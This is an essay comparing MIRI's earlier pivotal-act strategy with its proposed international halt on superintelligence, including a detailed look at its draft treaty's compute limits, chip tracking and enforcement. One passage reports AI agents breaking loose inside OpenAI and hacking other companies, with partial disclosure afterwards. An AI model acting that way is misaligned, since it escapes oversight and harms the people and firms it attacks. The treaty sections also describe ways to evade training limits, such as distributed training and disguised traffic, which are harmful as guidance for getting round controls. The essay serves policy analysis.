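# Is an International Halt on Superintelligence Another Pivotal Act? MIRI's Plan Compared with Other Theories of Change

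## What a pivotal act is and how MIRI came to ask for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the danger of human extinction from advanced AI. For years it hoped that researchers would learn to build one very capable AI safely, and that someone would then use it to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. Since 2023 it has asked governments to agree on a worldwide halt to developing such systems. The two plans may share a weakness, since each seems to depend on one enormous step succeeding.

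### The danger as MIRI sees it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction for newcomers, argue that once AI matches people in general ability, it is likely to go well past them soon afterwards. They give the example of the board game Go, where programs went from losing every match against the weakest human professionals to winning every match against the strongest within about a year. When they wrote, they could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

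Most of MIRI's pessimism concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. Bensinger and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very likely have the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that engineers cannot solve alignment by failing and trying again, as they usually do with dangerous technologies, because failure on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. He also saw no way for all developers to jointly limit themselves to weak, safe systems.

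The acute risk period is the time when someone could build a misaligned superintelligence and nothing reliably prevents it. A few responsible companies cannot end that period by stopping their own work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

A pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively raises the chance of a good long-term outcome. In MIRI's usage, someone typically uses powerful AI to carry it out. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI models. He gives this example to show the scale of such an act, not to recommend it.

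An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its actions are supposed to lead to the outcome it wants. When MIRI hoped for a pivotal act, the plan was for a laboratory to solve enough of alignment to trust one system with one very large task, which would end the acute risk period once completed. MIRI now hopes to persuade voters and officials of the danger, so that the major governments agree to a halt and nobody builds superintelligence while the agreement holds. A halt here means an internationally enforced stop to progress toward superintelligence, with no fixed end date. It goes further than a pause, which runs for a limited time or depends on what others do, and much further than pacing, under which work on the most capable models continues more slowly.

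### From alignment research to a proposed treaty

MIRI has changed its plan several times. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then looked into the question and decided that he had been completely wrong. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), a statement by MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts that the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It then spent several years building a community around existential risk, and in 2013 began a period of theoretical research on the foundations of intelligent agents.

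In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme of alignment research. Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, reported in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He said MIRI was regrouping and looking for plans that might still work, but late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "actually see a way out through hard work alone".

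In March 2023 Yudkowsky took his case to the general public in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too short. He wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, under an international agreement with powers of enforcement. He presented this as the minimum that governments would have to do.

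In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI made that demand its official aim. It named policy, communications and research as its objectives, and expected to give research the lowest priority. Its policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI set no end date for the halt, which would last until humanity's understanding of these systems had "drastically changed" and their owners could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people.

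MIRI did not want the halt to be permanent, and wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. But officials might find it hard to tell when work could safely resume. To get around this, Soares had proposed that researchers give up building AI from scratch and work instead on emulating human brains in software or enhancing human intelligence, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. He and Yudkowsky both held that people at their present level of ability should not attempt technical alignment and should leave it to enhanced successors. Others at MIRI had more hope for ordinary alignment research. For Soares and Yudkowsky, the main purpose of a halt is therefore to allow time for making smarter people, so it could last much longer than a delay for more safety testing.

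As a fallback, MIRI wanted governments that lacked the will for a moratorium to build an off-switch, meaning the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI development later if they decided to. It also thought that policy work might help later by setting precedents that policymakers could build on if a major but survivable AI disaster alarmed them.

MIRI's staff disagreed more than its official strategy suggests. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe reported that his colleagues agreed on the nature of the problem and the need for a global halt, but he was surprised by how much their theories of change differed. They also disagreed about what would persuade an audience. By the spring of 2024, the communications team's manager had concluded that this second disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

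Their largest publication was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, released on 16 September 2025. MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public" in its *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* newsletter, sent to supporters that summer. In his *Book Review*, the essayist Scott Alexander summarised the book's three parts, which make a basic case for the danger, tell a fictional story of how disaster might happen, and discuss what to do. He thought MIRI was betting that the public had tired of carefully hedged messages and might respond to an unambiguous one.

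In the same month, MIRI (2025) argued in a blog post that if governments banned all frontier AI development except for a single project under tight international control, by far the most likely outcome would be that everyone dies. In MIRI's view, international control would not make that project's researchers any better at alignment. The halt MIRI wants would therefore also bind the governments that impose it, and it would not end with a trusted team getting permission to go ahead. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty for such a halt.

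The campaign's effect on governments by then is unclear. In that year's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that several members of the US Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. A fundraising appeal is likely to present such things favorably, but MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action, and that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response.

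A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand electronic copies in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and urged readers to pass them on. They listed admirers as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January 2026. Much of their review of the year concerned AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to them, Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model by March, agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and agents were hacking other companies in July. They complained that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse things had been. These events fell short of the major disaster that MIRI had imagined in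 2024 as a possible turning point for policymakers, but they were much closer to one than anything that had happened before the strategy update.

### Why MIRI changed its mind

In its 2024 update, MIRI acknowledges the obvious difficulties of getting governments to adopt and enforce an international halt. It says that until recently it had placed "much more hope" in some solution that worked through aligned AI, despite how little technical progress anyone had made. It explains that it turned to a halt as it grew less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time and more hopeful about persuasion.

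MIRI lost hope partly because its research programme failed and partly because of new AI models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible to them that world-destroying AI was only a few ideas away, or none. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, raised partly by one answer of 52 years. Researchers who think they have about a decade, and whose last major research push largely failed, have some reason to look for ways to gain more time.

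MIRI's new hope in persuasion rested on public events in 2023. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and many readers with no background in the subject reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking each participant, including Bourgon, for their probability of a doomsday scenario. These events are signs that people in power would listen, but they are little evidence of whether any government would do what a halt requires, which is to give up a technology it wants and trust its rivals to do the same.

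Policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", MIRI wrote, "but all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed." It was choosing between small probabilities, so a small error in one estimate could change which plan looked best. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, wrote that she personally disagreed with the new priorities. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run. She also expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

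One reader of the update also questioned the pessimism about alignment itself. This reader estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before special relativity made it unnecessary, and such progress can look impossible until shortly before it happens. The objection has some force against any claim that alignment cannot be solved, but less against MIRI's claim that nobody will solve it in time. With a deadline of about ten years, it is unwise to rely on a breakthrough that might come at any point.

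In the same discussion, a commenter writing from MIRI's side was comfortable relying on the premise that researchers will not solve alignment in time. The commenter added that without this premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

MIRI therefore changed course because it had revised its estimate of what was feasible. It had stopped believing that anyone would be able to end the danger in time with one decisive action, but nowhere in the update did it argue that it would be wrong, or unwise in principle, for a small group to do so. Its goal also stayed the same. Among its new reasons for hope, it listed the possibility that humanity might take on a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period". In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes the same turn in the wider AI safety community. He writes that until about 2023, the conventional wisdom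 was that a global pause had only a slim chance and that people should prepare for a world in which the race continued. After ChatGPT, the chance looked better than expected, and people put more resources into a pause. Alexander now thinks that the community has moved too far toward that approach, so he has no obvious motive to favor MIRI's account.

An organisation that changes its plan because the odds have changed may end up with a plan of the same kind or a quite different one. Its reasons for changing are not enough to tell which, so the plans themselves have to be compared.

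### Four questions for comparing plans

A plan is narrow if its success depends mostly on one change, made by few actors at about the same time. Four questions help show how narrow a plan is. They are meant only for comparing plans, and none of them comes from a party to the debate.

One team with one AI system could in theory carry out a pivotal act, whereas a treaty requires governments to act. It matters a great deal whether two governments would be enough or nearly all must join.

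Interventions in AI development differ in how much they would change. Burning every GPU would destroy the means of building advanced AI, along with much else that runs on the same chips, while requiring companies to test their models before release would leave the industry mostly as it is.

Some changes work only if they happen all at once, while others can build up over years. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "pivotal process" for a change that is as large as a pivotal act but that many institutions bring about piece by piece.

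Burning GPUs and building an off-switch would have different results if they only partly succeeded. An AI that burned half of the world's GPUs might only delay the danger until factories had replaced them. If governments built an off-switch but hesitated to use it, they would not have stopped anything yet, but they could still use it later.

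## What MIRI's draft agreement would stop, and how

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025, sets out the terms of a halt in a model treaty of fifteen articles. A commentary on each article explains the team's choices and cites earlier arms control treaties. The team calls its numbers best guesses and expects real negotiators to change them.

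Every state that joined would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from building it. Because nobody knows how much more progress would produce a superintelligence, members would also have to stop work that moves materially toward one. For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build such a system, so an accuser would have to prove only that someone had broken a limit, not what they intended.

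People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could keep developing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The halt would apply to new general-purpose models more capable than the limits allow.

### A coalition led by two governments

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft is therefore intended for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues think the two leading powers, if worried enough, could draw or pressure nearly every other country into joining.

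The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would set policy and act only when all its members agreed. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training and update the limits. Its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other member states could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

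Those other states would get access to technology in return. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell such chips to outsiders. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, thinks of the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

The Council decides by consensus and must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this with continuous inspection of all declared facilities. Both countries would also run their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

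### Limits on training

The draft would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of these arithmetic operations used to train a model is called its training compute.

A developer would need permission for any training run using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if it saw worrying abilities. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

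A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so governments cannot realistically stop people from using them, but governments might still be able to stop large upgrades.

Developers had already exceeded the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI's team would rather limit abilities directly, but developers can only measure a model's abilities after training it, when it may be too late. Governments can limit compute in advance.

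Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. MIRI accepts that, in setting its ceiling, it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the halt begins. It is also betting that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little even if someone secretly improves those methods later. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake hard. That is a good argument for a low ceiling if one already believes that more training leads to a dangerous system, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts this.

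### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors cannot count arithmetic operations from outside a building, but they can look for the chips that perform them. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

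This limit makes sense given the limits on training, because the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would need years to reach the training ceiling. If each H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed in a common 16-bit number format, the cluster performs 6.4×10^15. It would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which training requires approval, and about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, and get 7.3 days and two years.

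One reader thought the chip limit far too strict, since 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, and those runs had not caused a catastrophe. The disagreement is about the ceiling on training compute, 10^24 FLOP, which is about 500 times lower than what those runs used. Anyone who accepts that ceiling needs a chip limit similar to the draft's.

Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could limit a facility to permitted work. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared computations. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator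 would have to switch the chips off.

Most existing chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres. Scher and colleagues set a timetable for finding them, starting with the largest clusters. The times below are based on their faster assumptions about the chips.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
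| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets closely match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the ceiling. Satellites and electricity records would reveal the largest sites, and inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to disguise a data centre. For smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, payments to owners who hand over their chips, and sting operations. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, so sales records will not be enough.

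The timetable does not quite match the treaty text, which gives each state 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. New chips should be easier to track because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines needed to produce them. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to its declared facility.

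An evader might also spread one training run over many small sites, each below the limit. The November text already banned this, but the ban was hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) reported simulations of such schemes and announced a revision. The limit now covers the chips' total memory as well as their speed, which makes a scattered network more expensive and harder to hide.

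MIRI considers the loophole closed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published the same month, is less optimistic about the whole approach. It calls the assumption that the most advanced training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile" and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect such training physically within a decade. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the limit on cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the search to intelligence agencies. But a lower cluster limit would make the search more intrusive, and a skilled evader might disguise the traffic.

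The draft also bans research on distributed training. If that ban worked, most of the deterioration would happen before a halt began, which is a reason to worry about a long delay in adopting one.

### Why the draft restricts research too

Limits on chips would stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4×10^21 FLOP in five years. That is below the monitored threshold, so a developer could do the training without asking anyone. At the speed assumed above, 16 unregistered chips would complete it in about a week.

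Governments could respond by cutting the chip limit to a third of its previous level each year, which would take it from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one after four years. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so inspectors would then be looking for ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these and think it would be wrong to try. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer hardware could also be used to violate an agreement.

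The threefold figure may be much too low. It comes from data up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training. In *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher, the draft's first-named author, compared models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of performance on a combined set of benchmarks, he tracked how the least compute any model had used to reach it fell over time. He found a yearly fall of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averaged the results. His overall estimate was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the monitored threshold in about a year and a half.

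A commenter objected that the method gave wildly different answers for different levels of performance, and that newer models may do well partly because their developers train them with the benchmarks in mind. The commenter agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress, and predicted that the compute needed would fall about 13-fold over the following year. Scher was also measuring how much compute developers need to match abilities that someone has already reached. Matching them is easier when developers can train on a stronger model's output, but nobody trying to build the first superintelligence would have another one to copy. His figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly the compute needed to reproduce today's best models will fall than to how soon a small project could overtake them.

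Other evidence points to slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three separate estimates of roughly threefold or fourfold progress a year. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* describes experiments in which most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a cap on training might slow this progress even without a ban on research. But even if the compute needed to train a given capability only halved each year, it would drop from the ceiling to below the monitored threshold in less than seven years, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades.

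Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own. They also worry that a quite different approach to AI might need very little compute, which would make counting chips of little use.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training, better AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must ban and which they may allow under supervision. Research on particular applications could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

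This part would be harder to verify than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and think that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. These measures would probably expose large secret projects, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be much harder to find.

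AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes combining several simple checks. Inspectors could receive digital information, work on site alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them, and examine hardware and research projects. This might work well for known companies, and it depends less on choosing the right number of chips. It would do little to uncover a secret project elsewhere, which is why the draft includes a long search for chips.

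### From a complaint to an attack

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, which the accused government would have to give within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the Council could order closer monitoring, make the government give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend that members take stronger action.

Except in emergencies, states would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by military force. The draft calls these Protective Actions. They must be proportionate and stop once the danger has passed, and the attacking state must publicly explain what it is doing. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The same rules cover countries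 that never joined or have left.

The Council would review an attack but would not have to approve it beforehand. If the United States or China vetoed an inspection, it could still be attacked, so each would have some reason to let inspectors in.

Scher and colleagues spell out these threats, which treaties often leave unspoken, because they think the agreement depends on deterrence. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Elsewhere they caution that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work.

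### What has to hold at the same time

For the agreement to work, several conditions would have to hold at once. The United States and China would both have to stay in it, and other countries with the means to build advanced AI would have to join or give way to pressure. Authorities would have to find nearly all the large clusters and distinguish training from permitted work. Training limits would have to be low enough from the start, and research limits would have to keep them low enough. A government tempted to break the agreement would have to believe that others would stop it in time, even though the draft leaves chips in existence and so allows some risk of a rapid breakout.

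Some of these parts can make up for weaknesses in others. A whistleblower might expose a cluster that satellites had missed, and a few hidden chips would matter less if training methods did not improve. But the agreement needs limits on both chips and research, because developers could get around a limit on research alone by using more chips, and a limit on chips alone by finding training methods that need fewer.

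The models that already exist must also be safe enough to leave running. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance research toward superintelligence. If a later model could, governments would have to monitor how people used it as well as what they trained, which Scher and colleagues say could prove very difficult or even impossible. The halt would let people keep using any model finished before it began, so the safety condition becomes harder to meet as companies release more capable models.

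In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also said that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated all three judgements when they published the work under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026.

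### A route in six stages

Because that political will is missing, an appendix to the draft describes how governments might work up to the agreement. Scher and colleagues call this path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

In stage one, the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They begin tracking chips, share some information and fund research on verification. In stage two, they set up secure channels between senior officials. Each year they confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and the locations of their data centres, and they give notice of large training runs. Other countries begin to disclose some information voluntarily.

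In stage three, the two governments negotiate the actual limits and test ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in stage four. Stage five is the halt itself, when governments put resources into alignment and into problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. In stage six, once they have met the conditions for ending the halt, they put their solutions into practice and build superintelligence safely.

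If governments located most of the large clusters and tested their inspection methods in the early stages, they would have a much better chance of meeting the draft's targets for the first hundred days. But the appendix does not ban large training runs until stage four. Until then, companies could keep building more capable models, and the limits would become harder to enforce in the ways described above.

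MIRI writes in its summary that it does not expect governments to adopt the full agreement immediately, but thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could make them act quickly. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommends against smaller first steps that would let AI research continue for now, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

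## The case that a halt is still one decisive event

An international halt can be described as a pivotal act carried out by governments. MIRI once hoped that a laboratory would end the acute risk period by completing one very large task, and it now hopes that governments will end it through one very large agreement. It is wary of smaller steps that would let research continue in the meantime.

Few people have directly called an international halt a pivotal act. In one online discussion, a commenter wrote that nothing about pivotal acts is inherently unilateral, and that an ordinary moratorium would count as one if it helped. The other participant reserved the term for acts enforced by superhuman means, and expected any such act to surprise nearly everyone with influence. MIRI does not use the term in its 2024 communications strategy. The comparison is therefore mostly an inference from what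 MIRI's researchers used to mean by a pivotal act and what MIRI now says about the halt.

### A definition meant to exclude things

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on Yudkowsky's reference site that dates from 2015, gives the fullest account of the term. It defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers at first applied the word "pivotal" to catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they reserved it for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Such an event either secures a win or drastically raises the chance of one.

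Arbital calls this a guarded definition because people are likely to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher proposes a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may be real, but the paper would be only one small input among many into what Arbital calls a "large pool of goodness", and the basic situation would stay the same.

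An effective halt would pass this test more easily than most policies. If companies were about to build a superintelligence and a treaty stopped them, the treaty would be the main reason nobody had built one.

Arbital also describes an AI that its operators bar from modelling human minds in detail, but that can still build a brain scanner. The operators use the scanner to copy fifty researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so thirty years of work would take a little over a day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the event as pivotal because they could do decades or centuries of unhurried work instead of rushing.

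A halt would change the same balance from the other side, by holding back everyone who might build a superintelligence before the alignment researchers are ready. This parallel is an inference, and an imperfect one, because governments would have to keep the halt in place for thirty years to give researchers that much time.

Arbital's list of possible pivotal acts includes a limited AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence. In "the nice case" the AI would do this only temporarily, so a temporary ban can count. The list also includes human enhancement strong enough to make the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. Soares and Yudkowsky want a halt mainly to allow time for such enhancement, so their halt would lead up to another act on the list, although one could then say that the enhancement is the decisive event and the halt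 is preparation for it.

The entry on Arbital's list that most resembles a treaty fits less well. Arbital counts a "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime" for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, without giving a reason. MIRI's draft agreement would create much less than a world government. But a world government could monitor dangerous technologies and still let someone build a superintelligence, which the agreement exists to prevent. If the agreement's inspectors succeeded, they would achieve the same thing as the limited AI on Arbital's list.

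### Three kinds of halt in a deck of cards

Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a disaster. All other AI systems are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would prevent the good outcomes along with the catastrophic ones. Arbital therefore considers such an event astronomically significant but "not necessarily good". MIRI has the same reservation and is not asking for a permanent ban. But if the alternative is almost certain extinction, even a permanent ban would make a large positive difference, and someone who shares MIRI's estimates could reasonably call it pivotal.

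Arbital gives the example of a card that raises the share of red aces in a deck from 10 percent to 90 percent, and counts this as pivotal even though the game continues. MIRI's halt has its best claim to be a pivotal act if it would similarly change the odds of later outcomes. To do that, it would have to last long enough, perhaps decades, and the work done during it would have to succeed.

The effect of a halt depends heavily on how likely it is to last long enough and how likely the work is then to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance at each step is even, and that the share of red aces rises from 10 to 90 percent if both steps succeed but stays at 10 otherwise. The overall chance of a red ace is then 30 percent, three times what it was, which is arguably still a drastic improvement. If the chance at each step were only one in ten, the overall chance would be 10.8 percent.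 Arbital describes a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent as highly desirable but not pivotal, and the same presumably applies to a halt with those odds.

A short delay mostly slows the dealing. Arbital gives the example of a card that slows it by 1 percent, which it does not count as significant. A five-year delay would slow the dealing much more, but if nobody used the time to prepare, the next ace would be as likely to be black as before.

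A halt meant to be long could also end early. In *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff*, a discussion of whether to stop AI or develop it slowly, one participant worries that a global shutdown might begin before AI could do much alignment research, and might also ban a lot of safety research. The shutdown could then end after some years because countries had changed leaders, power had shifted between them, or verification had become harder. Developers might then go quickly through the remaining steps to superintelligence, at about the same risk as if there had been no shutdown.

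### How long a delay has to be

In June 2022, people who used the term "pivotal act" argued about whether it could include delaying AGI. Raymond Arnold (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that others were stretching the term to cover "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades". He thought most of them had picked it up from context and had never read the Arbital entry.

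One commenter replied that a delay can be a pivotal act if someone has a second plan that uses it. If that plan is sure to work as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough. Without a second plan, the delay has to last as long as needed, for instance until researchers have fully solved alignment. All the pivotal acts this commenter had seen from Yudkowsky were open-ended in this way. The commenter preferred open-ended delays because people who count on doing something very new within a fixed number of years are often wrong.

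Another participant had raised the matter in person with people who used the term loosely. They had no second plan and seemed not to have realized they needed one. Someone else in the discussion had a rough plan to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time. This person expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve in the roughly six-month lead OpenAI then had over the rest of the world.

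MIRI's halt is open-ended too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, argues that without a lasting moratorium, researchers may never have enough time to make advanced AI safe. It says people can mostly decide later how to use that time. One possibility it mentions is a slow, cautious international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

A halt without a definite second plan has to be able to last almost indefinitely, even if it is reasonable not to plan decades of research in advance. The commenter who called a moratorium a pivotal act doubted that it would last that long with the available means of enforcement. This commenter thought the obstacles were political rather than physical, and hoped that limited AI systems might eventually make enforcement more reliable, for example by improving cybersecurity and the control of chips. The new plan would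 then include part of the older one.

Participants in a 2024 exchange also disagreed about whether a pivotal act must buy a lot of time. One insisted that it must, while another cited Arbital's example of fifty fast researchers, who would drastically change the odds of success without guaranteeing it. On that reading, a halt of uncertain length could still be pivotal if it raised the chance of a good outcome enough.

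Some readers of Arnold's post objected to the term. One stopped reading the Arbital entry partway through, annoyed that it laid down how "AI alignment researchers" use words when it probably described half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another thought that a phrase as catchy as "pivotal act" was bound to lose its meaning and suggested "gigayear benefit" instead. A third thought the term encouraged people to look for heroic acts, which rarely make complex systems safe. The definition has no authority outside the group that adopted it, but it is a good standard for comparing MIRI's two plans because MIRI's own researchers belonged to that group.

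One participant, who was generally unsure how to think about pivotal acts, defended keeping the term strict. They wrote that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period, even if people carried out all of them.

### The same standard in MIRI's communications strategy

MIRI now judges legislation in a similar way. In its 2024 communications strategy, written by its communications manager, MIRI says its objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believes that "nothing less than this" will keep misaligned AI from destroying humanity, and it worries that the usual political bargaining will reduce most legislation to ineffective compromises.

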